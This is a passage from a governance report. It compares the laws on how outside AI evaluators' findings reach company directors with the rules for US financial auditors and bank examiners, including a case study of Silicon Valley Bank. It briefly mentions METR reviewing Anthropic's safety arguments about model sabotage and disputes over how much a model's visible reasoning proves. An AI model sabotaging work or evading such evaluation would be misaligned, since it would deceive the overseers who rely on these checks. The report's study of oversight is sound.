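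Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, though it is not entirely clear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic runs with Accenture counts as one. The company may not make payment depend on the audit's result, and the auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest. The auditor must also have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

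The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the act. The company can restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on company premises and impose confidentiality terms. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. Directors would find the assessment of these staff especially useful because it concerns whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority.

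The report goes to the company, and the act doesn't specify who there must read it. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

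Even the two authorities have no clear right to the full text. They can request access to the report, but only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the authorities might obtain one.

The company must keep the full report while the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Directors can normally inspect their company's records, so they could ask to read it. A sensible general counsel would probably show it to them anyway, since directors would not want to learn from the press about an embarrassing public list of material deviations. However, the public version is likely to omit security weaknesses, which a risk committee would particularly want to know about.

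METR can publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, but the act gives the auditor no such right if it thinks the company has redacted too much, and the confidentiality terms might prevent it from doing so. The company also doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, although next year's auditor could report that the company had ignored them. Because the audit is annual, its findings would reach directors before a particular launch only by chance.

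Only the attorney general can sue for a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Complaints from staff

The Illinois act names directors as recipients in one place. Large developers must let certain employees anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the act, and must share these reports and the company's responses with "officers and directors" at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it.

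California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a company to share complaints and its responses to them with officers and directors each quarter. PRIA's *California SB 53*, a summary on a policy-tracking site, describes this as a duty to "brief officers and directors each quarter". That understates the rule, because the company has to share the complaints and responses themselves, and a manager's presentation would not be enough.

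SB 53 has no similar rule for evaluators' findings. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists a developer's main duties, which are to publish its safety framework and a report on each new model on its website, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer's report on a new model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A company might satisfy this by naming the evaluator and saying how long the evaluator had access to the model. The company must also summarise the results of its risk assessments, which may include outside tests, but it writes that summary itself.

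Embedded evaluators cannot use the complaints channel either, because it is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's six people at Anthropic do similar work, but METR employs them. An Anthropic employee who believed that managers had suppressed a METR warning about a catastrophic danger could report that, and the directors would have to receive the report. This indirect route is the only one in either state's law by which an outsider's finding must reach directors.

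The rule on sharing complaints with directors may also be hard to enforce. The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish or transmit a required document, make truthful statements, have an audit, report an incident or follow its own framework. A court might not count a failure to share complaints as any of these.

### California's auditors and verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about the people who assess AI companies. CIO Dive describes the laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire such an assessor.

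*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), as enacted, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage would probably not count as covered audits.

AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois act. It bars auditors whose financial, business, employment or other ties to the company could reasonably be thought to compromise their independence, which might well cover the Accenture arrangement. Auditors also may not assess their own work. Anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as an employee of the company may not work on the audit for 12 months. These rules would address several of Desai's complaints about the accord, though licensed accountants can satisfy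 the law by following their own professional standards.

The law requires that the auditor "shall provide the auditee with a report". The auditee is the company, and the law does not specify whether its safety team, chief executive or board should receive the report. The auditor must state the audit's scope, results, suggested remedies and limits, including gaps in the evidence it had. A director who obtained the report could therefore judge how far to rely on it. The law does not require the auditor to send a copy to the state.

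If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. AB 1405 also protects employees who report the auditor's violations, but gives them no similar protection for reporting that the audited company has ignored a finding.

The other law, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each must report annually to "the agency and Legislature". The report covers the organization's standards, methods, funding and governance, but not what it found at any company.

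Companies have a reason to hire these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognition. It must consider whether a verifier is free from the assessed company's control, including through "contractual safeguards" where appropriate. The agency could reasonably treat a right to speak privately with the company's directors as one of these safeguards. Its advisory working groups must include AI safety experts, who could suggest this.

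### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. So the act doesn't require outside audits or a channel for complaints to reach the directors.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send a new state office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The penalties are the same as in Illinois, and no duty in the text mentions the board.

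The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services and can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department also regulates banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules require the head of information security at those firms to report in writing to the governing body at least once a year. Its officials therefore know how to write a rule about informing directors, but it is less clear whether the RAISE Act authorizes them to write one for AI companies.

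### Regulators or directors

The table covers outside findings, except where it mentions staff complaints.

| Law | Outside review required? | Named recipient | Board named? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not by the Act; yes under the Code, with exceptions | AI Office | Yes, in the Code, to oversee risk | Normally by market release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
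| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 | Public, state agency and attorney general, all with redactions | Only for staff complaints | 30 days after the company receives the report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No | None for the findings themselves | Only for staff complaints | None for findings | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | No | The "auditee" | No | None | Removal of the auditor from the register; referral to the attorney general |
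| California SB 813 | No | None for findings | No | None for findings | Loss of the verifier's recognition |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None for the findings themselves | No | None for findings | $1 million, then $3 million |

State legislators have mostly chosen to inform regulators and the public. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will get risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 72 hours and each audit within a month. Directors will get staff complaints, but legislators did not extend that rule to findings from outsiders. This may simply be because Illinois borrowed much of its act from California and New York, whose laws did not provide for an audit report.

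There are good reasons to put regulators ahead of directors. Officials do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs or for information about the rest of the company. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so they may not fully share the public's interest in limiting catastrophic risks. Legislators may also have been reluctant to tell boards how to work, since that is usually a matter for the state where the company is incorporated. That state is often Delaware, whose courts already expect directors to monitor serious risks.

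State authorities can pursue a company that hides a risk, skips an audit or breaks its own framework, but these laws do not let them stop a launch because an outsider found a problem. Directors can stop a launch, but the company does not have to tell them what the outsider found. The EU avoids part of this problem because the Commission can restrict a model.

Illinois could close most of the gap by requiring companies to give directors the unredacted audit report the day it arrives. This would reveal no secrets outside the company and would cost very little. It would not cover tests that evaluators run between audits, so a better rule would apply to any outside finding about catastrophic risk.

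Companies could make reporting to directors enforceable without a new law. All three states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties and organises its internal governance. A company could write there that the board's safety committee receives every evaluator's full report before a launch. In Illinois, the auditor would then have to check whether the company had kept that promise. OpenAI already makes a smaller promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, to present material changes in the framework to its safety committee. But because companies can be penalised for breaking such promises, their lawyers have a reason to keep them small.

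## Financial auditors and the audit committee

US securities law has required financial auditors to report findings to a company's directors for more than twenty years, but none of the four AI laws requires a company to show its directors an outsider's findings. Companies listed on a US exchange must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. The firm answers to the audit committee, a group of independent directors, not to the managers who prepared the accounts.

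The channel between auditors and audit committees took decades to build. According to FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication "integral"* (2012), an earlier American standard on communication between the two took effect in January 1989. In 1995, Congress added a way for auditors' findings to reach the securities regulator. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the audit committee in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audit firms and adopted a new communications standard in 2012.

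### Who hires the auditor

Most of the law is in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (§ 78j–1 of the U.S. Code). It makes the audit committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and requires the auditor to report directly to the committee. The committee also resolves disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting.

Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes this a condition of being listed. An exchange must bar the shares of a company that breaks the rule, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, also protects the committee from managers. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The company must pay the auditor and the committee's own advisers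 what the committee thinks appropriate. A finance chief who dislikes a finding therefore can't cut the auditor's fee or replace the firm, and can only complain to the committee.

At a newly listed company, the rule requires one committee member to meet the full independence tests at once, a majority after 90 days, and all of them after a year. Anthropic would come under the rule once it lists its shares. Its accounting firm would then report directly to its directors, while METR, an evaluator, would have no published route to them.

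Section 10A also restricts the auditor's other work for the company and its ties to it. An audit firm may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, run its internal audit or perform management functions for it. The committee must approve any other service in advance. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for the firm in the previous year. The White House accord has no comparable rules for AI auditors.

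### What the auditor must tell directors

The PCAOB's *AS 1301* is the standard on communications with audit committees. Some of the required subjects concern planning, such as the timing of the audit and the largest risks. The more revealing ones concern what happened once the work began:

- The auditor discusses the most difficult judgements in the accounts, such as estimates that depend on managers' subjective assumptions. It explains whether it thinks them reasonable and identifies any bias it has found. If it has discussed other permissible accounting treatments with managers, it reports those too, and which one it prefers.
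- It reports disagreements with management that could be significant to the accounts or to its report, "whether or not satisfactorily resolved".
- It reports significant difficulties, such as delays by managers, staff who were unavailable, unreasonable restrictions, or too little time.
- It hands over the list of errors that managers have left uncorrected. It also reports errors that they did correct, unless these were clearly trivial, if nobody might have found them without the audit.
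- It passes on other material written communications between itself and management.

Under a rule like the one on corrected errors, METR would have had to tell Anthropic's directors about any significant problems that the company fixed between drafts of the sabotage report METR reviewed in 2025.

The rule on written communications is probably the best protection against filtering by management, because managers still get the auditor's letters but cannot decide whether the committee hears about them.

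Two other rules help directors notice when managers are looking for a more agreeable opinion. The auditor must tell the committee about significant issues it discussed with managers in connection with its appointment. If the auditor has a concern about a significant matter and knows that managers consulted another accountant about it, the auditor must also give the committee its views on that matter.

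The auditor works with the finance staff every day, so managers usually hear about a problem first. The standard lets managers present some subjects to the committee themselves, including critical estimates and unusual transactions. But the auditor must take part in that discussion, confirm to the committee that the managers covered the matter adequately, and supply anything they left out. OpenAI has published no rule requiring an outside evaluator to be present and correct its leaders when they brief the safety committee.

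The auditor can speak or write to the committee, but it must record in its working papers what it communicated. It must communicate everything before it issues its audit report, and earlier if a matter is significant or needs action. In an urgent case, it can tell the committee's chair first. The company needs the audit report to publish its annual accounts, so directors hear from the auditor while they can still insist on a change.

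AS 1305, a separate PCAOB standard, is stricter about form. It requires the auditor to describe serious weaknesses in the company's financial reporting controls, in writing, to both management and the audit committee before issuing its report. The most serious kind, a material weakness, leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get into the accounts unnoticed. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. This second definition sets how serious a problem must be before directors hear of it, a threshold that proposals for AI evaluators often leave to managers.

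The New York Stock Exchange also requires a listed company's audit committee to hold separate private sessions, from time to time, with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. The committee must review with the outside auditor any problems in the audit and management's response to them. Because the private sessions are routine, a director doesn't have to justify asking managers to leave in order to hear from the auditor alone.

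Many other countries use ISA 260, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers many of the same topics, including significant difficulties and findings, but refers to "those charged with governance" because boards differ from country to country. It also requires the auditor to consider whether communication with this group was adequate for the audit, and to act if it was not. National law determines who hires the auditor.

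### From a suspected crime to the regulator

Section 10A also covers cases where the auditor finds signs of an illegal act and the company does nothing. Congress wrote this part in 1995, and the SEC's rules under it took effect on 17 April 1997. One aim was to expose fraud before it caused losses and lawsuits, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997).

Suppose an auditor discovers early in 2027 that a listed company may have recorded bribes as consulting fees. The case is invented, but the duties come from the statute.

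| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the law requires next |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The auditor finds suspicious payments | It must decide whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the accounts |
| Friday 5 February | The auditor decides that bribery is likely | It must tell the appropriate managers as soon as practicable, and make sure that the audit committee is adequately informed |
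| Wednesday 10 March | Managers have not acted and the board has not made them. The auditor concludes that the effect on the accounts is material and that it cannot issue its standard report | It must report its conclusions directly to the full board as soon as practicable |
| Thursday 11 March | The board receives the report | The company must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice |
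| Friday 12 March | The day ends and the auditor has received no copy | It must resign or send the SEC its report, within one business day |
| Monday 15 March | The auditor's own deadline | The SEC must get the report even if the auditor has resigned |

In this example, the managers and directors have nearly five weeks to deal with the problem quietly because the early steps have no fixed deadline. Once the auditor formally reports to the board, the SEC hears within two business days if everybody obeys the law. The auditor doesn't need the company's permission to report to the SEC. Nobody can sue it privately over the contents of that report, and the SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send one.

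The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review* (2025), a notice about the paperwork involved. The SEC let the rule's paperwork clearance lapse in 2021 because the law did not require clearance for fewer than ten. One explanation for the low number is that the rule works, because managers who know the process can end with a report to the SEC fix problems before the auditor writes to the board. Another is that some auditors resign early or avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to report. The number of reports does not show which is more common.

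### Whether directors get what the rules promise

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Inspectors read the firms' working papers, so they can check whether an auditor recorded making the required disclosures to the audit committee. In 2024 they reviewed parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms, choosing some based on risk and others by methods that included random selection.

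The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists failure to communicate with audit committees as one of the two most common breaches of PCAOB rules, apart from a lack of evidence for the auditor's opinion. Some auditors had not told the committee about significant risks they had identified. Others had not described estimates that depended on highly subjective assumptions, or had not provided a complete list of uncorrected errors. The staff found such failures at all types of firm. Inspectors choose many audits for their risk, so the results do not show how common these failures are among audits in general.

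Directors of smaller companies may miss more important information. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2024), a guide for these companies' auditors, lists the required communications that inspectors most often find missing. One is the notice of all material weaknesses and significant deficiencies in controls under AS 1305, so even after decades of rules, some auditors fail to tell directors about serious weaknesses.

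Directors are more positive. The PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026) reports the views of more than 250 chairs, 82% of them at companies audited by the six largest networks of firms. The chairs often said they valued calls before meetings, private sessions and informal discussions. Several liked hearing from the lead partner between meetings about new problems. Ninety percent said their auditor had discussed critical audit matters with them, which are the especially difficult judgements that auditors must also describe in their public reports.

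These chairs had accepted a regulator's invitation, so they may be more diligent than most and had some reason to sound diligent. Neither the inspections nor the conversations measure how often a committee made managers change something because of what the auditor said.

Only 65% of the chairs in these conversations had reviewed the PCAOB's latest inspection report on their auditor or the information on its website. Many relied mainly on the audit firm to tell them what the inspectors had found, through slides or summaries of varying depth. Inspectors' criticism therefore often reaches the committee through the firm being criticized, just as an evaluator's findings may reach an AI company's board through its managers.

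The inspectors may also have become more lenient. The share of inspected Big Four audits without enough evidence for the auditor's opinion fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, a figure calculated by an AI model and checked by the author. The article notes that the SEC has replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. It also raises the possibility that the firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but describes this as speculation. Firms can privately contest drafts of their inspection reports, so the public cannot tell what has changed.

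The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, is less worried by such findings. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That is reassuring about the accounts, but it doesn't show whether the auditor passed on everything it should have to directors. Penalties have also become less likely. The SEC announced no enforcement action against an audit firm in 2025, after seven in 2024 and 17 in 2023, according to the law review article *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*.

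The law lets audit firms discuss unpublished inspection findings with their clients' audit committees, and the blog post suggests that committees ask about any differences between the draft inspection report and the final one. An AI company's directors could likewise ask METR about any differences between the draft and final versions of its reviews.

### Boilerplate, late news and client pressure

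A long list of compulsory subjects encourages standard text, and a committee that gets much the same slides every year may stop reading them. Some evidence supports this concern. The average number of critical audit matters in public reports keeps falling, and the PCAOB has been studying why. Its staff also praise audit firms that use templates for their communications with committees. But templates are a sensible response to inspectors' repeated finding that auditors leave things out. Some of the required material is also hard to make generic, such as the list of uncorrected errors, which is specific to each year.

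Late delivery is a more serious objection. AS 1301 requires timely communication, but its only fixed deadline is the issuance of the auditor's report. An auditor could raise a difficult estimate a few days before the company is due to publish, when directors have little time and a strong reason to accept management's number. The good partners whom the chairs described would have called weeks earlier, but that depends on the partner. Even a late warning from an auditor comes before publication, though, whereas an AI evaluator's report may not arrive until after the model has launched.

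The company also pays the auditor, which wants to keep the client. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the hiring decision from managers to the committee, but the committee can still ask managers what they think of the auditor. The chairs told the PCAOB that they most often assess the auditor through discussions with management and committee members, and frequently through surveys that include managers. A finance chief who is annoyed by the auditor can say so in the survey. The committee should also have the auditor's own account of the disagreements and delays, and can judge whether the finance chief is complaining about poor work or unwelcome questions. The auditor is therefore still under some pressure to please managers, though less than if managers did the hiring.

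### What depends on the law and on accounting

Much of this works because a listed company must have an auditor and has trouble publishing its accounts if the auditor refuses to sign. By contrast, if METR stopped working with Anthropic, Anthropic could still release its next model. PCAOB inspectors check whether auditors have told directors what they should, but nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way. Evaluators also lack the protection from private lawsuits that auditors have when they report to the SEC.

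Auditors can report a list of uncorrected errors because they and the company accept the same accounting rules, which determine what counts as an error, and because each error has an amount. METR and Anthropic have no such standard for deciding how much a model's visible reasoning proves. When METR thought Anthropic was too confident about this, it could explain why but could not point to a rule that Anthropic had misapplied. An evaluator could still give directors a list of unresolved concerns, but managers could more easily dismiss each item as a difference of opinion.

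Section 10A would seldom force anyone to report a dangerous model, because a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. The later steps also require a material effect on the accounts. Fines under the state AI laws would hardly be material at companies this large, though a European fine might be.

The first step has no such threshold. An auditor who learns during the audit that the company has probably broken a law must make sure that the committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. If a financial auditor found that a listed AI developer had broken its own published safety framework, a violation that the three state laws penalise, it might have to make sure the audit committee knew. Anthropic's auditors may already have this duty, since Section 10A counts a company as an issuer once it has filed to sell shares. But financial auditors have little reason to look at how engineers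 handle safety alarms, so they would probably find such a failure only by chance.

Several features of financial audits can work without a statute or accounting rule, and some proposals would copy them for AI evaluators. An evaluator can report that managers delayed its work or restricted its access even if there is no agreed theory of AI risk. If its contract with the company allows, it can also send the committee copies of its important letters to managers and meet the directors without managers present.

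## Bank examiners and the directors of the banks they examine

Bank examiners also report their findings to directors, but they work for the government, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss them as it can an auditor. Three federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, examines some state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, examines most other state-chartered banks.

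### From the exit meeting to the board's reply

An examination begins with fieldwork, in which examiners read the bank's records, interview staff and test samples of its loans or controls. At a large bank, examiners work all year on a series of examinations, each covering a single subject such as liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). At the end of each examination, they present their conclusions at an exit meeting, where managers usually hear them for the first time.

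The Federal Reserve has told its examiners of smaller institutions to record who attended the meeting where they discuss their findings with the bank, which significant findings they discussed, and what managers (and directors, where applicable) thought of them. If the final report differs from what the examiners said at the meeting, they must explain the difference to the bank and document it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), which instructs the Federal Reserve's own staff, rules out any material difference between the report and what examiners said at the meeting. It also instructs examiners to invite the bank's views on whether a finding is justified. Managers can therefore argue against a finding before directors read it, but the examiners write the report and the bank has no right to redact it.

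The main Federal Reserve rules on what happens next are in a 2013 letter known as SR 13-13, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*. Under it, written reports generally go to the board or to one of its standing committees, such as audit or risk. The letter defines two kinds of finding:

- A matter requiring attention (MRA) is an important problem that the bank must fix within a reasonable period.
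- A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is one that the bank must start fixing at once. It could pose a significant risk to the bank's safety and soundness, involve a significant breach of the law, or repeat a criticism that the bank has neglected.

Examiners word each finding as something the board, its committee or the bank "is required to" do, and they set a deadline. If the bank is too slow to deal with a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), they can turn it into a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Under the 2008 version of the guidance, the Federal Reserve also wanted its letters to specify whether directors had to act themselves or could delegate the work while remaining accountable for it. Large banks get an annual report that lists every unresolved finding, so that directors can see which problems are most urgent.

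The board must then reply in writing with what the bank has done or plans to do. The report form that the banking agencies have long shared also has a page that directors sign to confirm they have personally reviewed the report. The bank keeps this page on file for the next examination. A committee may sign for the board only if it includes outside directors and the full board has delegated the review to it. Signing makes it harder for directors to claim later that managers kept the report from them, though it proves little about how carefully they read it. The OCC's handbook calls for examiners to meet the board, or a committee with outside directors, after the directors have read the report.

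Under SR 13-13, a finding stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has fixed the problem. They may examine the subject again or, for an MRA, rely on the bank's internal audit department after reviewing the department's working papers. They must record why they closed the finding and tell the bank in writing. If the fix is inadequate, they can start an investigation or an enforcement action.

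The final check has since become lighter. Guynn and Williams tell examiners not to repeat internal audit's work unless the department is ineffective, does not exist or has not checked the repair. They also tell examiners to close a finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and to issue a new one if it does not. This frees examiners for other work and is sensible where internal audit is good. But if a bank's internal audit is weak and its examiners have not yet noticed, the bank will in effect check its own repairs.

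### Which findings should go to the board?

By 2017 the Federal Reserve was worried that examiners were giving directors too much of the managers' work. Its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) set out principles for the boards of the largest firms and separated their duties more clearly from those of senior managers. It also proposed changing SR 13-13 so that examiners would send most findings to senior managers for correction. The board would have to act on a finding only if it concerned the board's own duties or if managers had failed to fix the problem, but it would still be responsible for holding managers to account.

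The case for telling a bank's managers first is much the same as the case for telling an AI company's managers first. The weakness is in the exception for managers who fail to act, because somebody has to notice the failure and managers are unlikely to report it themselves. Examiners would discover it when they followed up, but that might be a year later.

The Federal Reserve finished only part of the plan. Its final guidance, issued in February 2021, covers holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets and describes five attributes of an effective board. For example, directors tell managers what information they need and support the independence of internal audit. The rule on where findings go, SR 13-13, still had its 2013 wording at the end of July 2026. *Supervisory Developments*, a 2026 Federal Reserve report, also describes examiners as sending findings confidentially to both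 managers and the board.

Since late 2025 the agencies have instead narrowed what counts as a finding. Under Guynn and Williams' instructions, which update an October 2025 version, examiners may issue an MRA or MRIA on safety and soundness grounds only if they judge in good faith that the problem, left alone, creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already caused such harm. They can raise lesser problems as non-binding "supervisory observations". SR 13-13 had abolished observations as a separate category to focus directors on the real deficiencies, but the Federal Reserve has said it will amend the letter to bring them back.

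A bank that finds a serious problem itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair will normally receive an observation instead of a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). That gives managers a good reason to look for problems. But SR 13-13 requires a board to reply to an MRA but not to an observation, so directors may depend on managers to tell them how serious the problem was.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its open findings and closing or downgrading those that did not meet the new standard. At the end of 2025, 1,007 findings were open at the smallest banking organisations, 154 at regional ones and 457 at the largest. At the smallest and regional organisations, the largest category was information technology and operational risk, which includes cyber risk.

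The OCC and the FDIC put similar limits into a regulation. It took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes, so its limits are only guidance. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the standard as the two agencies proposed it, before some modifications. An examiner could issue an MRA only for one of two things:

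- a practice contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that had materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund;
- an actual violation of a banking law or regulation.

The OCC's earlier policy also covered departures from sound governance, internal control or risk management that could harm the bank, which is a looser test. The OCC has now published its manual on MRAs, which used to be internal, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the FDIC is dropping its own term for these findings, "Matters Requiring Board Attention", which made clear that examiners wanted the board's attention.

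The OCC and FDIC received 36 comments on the rule. One supporter of the rule said that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents replied that poor policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. Some also objected to the rule's definition of an unsafe practice, which requires that material harm be "likely". The agencies must find an unsafe practice before they can take many enforcement actions, and these opponents said that once harm was likely, it would often be too late to prevent it. The agencies answered that the claim about early signs did not match their experience, and that examiners could still raise weak procedures as observations.

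Most findings about AI models would fail this kind of test because most of the harm might fall on people outside the company. Applying the banking rules to AI evaluators would require a different definition of harm.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, mostly technology and life sciences companies, withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, the bank's holding company had 31 open findings when the bank closed, about three times as many as comparable firms. One, a matter requiring attention (MRA) from August 2021, was about how finely the bank graded the risk of its loans, while others concerned central parts of how the bank was run.

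According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks. They used the supervisors' records and interviewed Federal Reserve staff. The review is therefore better evidence of what supervisors said than of what directors understood.

| Date | What supervisors told the bank | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Weaknesses in managing interest rate risk | Written advisories or spoken observations |
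| 2 November 2021 | Foundational shortcomings in managing liquidity | Six findings, at least one an MRIA |
| 31 May 2022 | Weak board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Three MRIAs |
| August 2022 | Governance deficient, liquidity still satisfactory | Ratings letter, which also announced an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable simulations of interest rate risk | One MRA |

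Directors knew that supervisors were unhappy. The first MRIA of May 2022 criticised the board itself, whose oversight of risk management was "not adequate", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. One director told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth. This is often true, but it treated the problem too lightly at a company that had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021.

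It is less clear how well the directors understood the bank's liquidity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SVBFG Liquidity Planning Target Supervisory Letter* (2023) is addressed to the chief executive, Greg Becker, care of the bank's regulatory affairs department. It is dated 2 November 2021, nearly ten weeks after the examiners finished, and became public only after the bank failed. The address does not show who else received a copy, but under SR 13-13 such a letter would generally have gone to the board or a committee. The examination covered how the bank managed its liquidity and deliberately excluded how much it had, so a director who read the whole letter might still not have known whether the bank had enough cash.

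Directors depended on managers for that information, but managers' updates did not appropriately highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022. The bank had been failing its own stress tests since July. Managers had responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions, which hid some of the risk.

The examiners' grades were reassuring as well. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly noting weak risk management. They rated its liquidity strong in May 2021, six months before the six findings. A busy director might reasonably have noticed the grades more than the criticisms.

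The most damaging omission concerned interest rates. The bank had put customers' deposits into long-dated securities, which lose value when rates rise, and it had exceeded its own limits for this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with one such breach by changing an assumption about how long deposits would stay. Examiners noticed weaknesses in three successive annual examinations but issued no formal finding for the board to answer until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

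Formally delivering findings to the board did not get the problems fixed either. The *Executive Summary* concludes that the board put short-run profits ahead of managing risk and often treated supervisors' findings as "a compliance exercise". Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. Under SR 13-13, a board can give examiners a written plan with dates without changing anything that would cost the bank money.

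In the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB 2021 Supervisory Ratings Letter* (2023), the supervisors announced an informal, non-public agreement meant to hold the board and executives accountable for the root causes. They spent more than seven months developing it, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in his cover letter to the review (Federal Reserve (2023)) that the directors had failed to hold senior leaders accountable and that his own supervisors had failed to take "forceful enough action".

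Supporters and critics of the new limits on findings can both cite Silicon Valley Bank. The OCC and FDIC use it as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks, and examiners did write a good deal about process while the bank's bonds lost value. Had the new standard applied then, a strict reading of it should have led them to issue a finding on interest rates much earlier.

But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review also partly blame an earlier policy change that reduced the burden on banks and required more proof from supervisors. In some cases, this made staff slower to act and reluctant to escalate problems. Guynn and Williams also require examiners to have enough evidence to make their estimate of the probability and severity of harm plausible. An examiner in May 2022 might have struggled to show that a weak board would probably cost the bank money, as it later did.

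The Federal Reserve is also changing who makes such decisions. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, announced that the Fed would group its supervisors into five regions, each with one accountable leader. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that she linked the change to a preliminary independent review of the failure and complained that too many committees had delayed action and made it unclear who was accountable.

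### Reports that the bank may not publish

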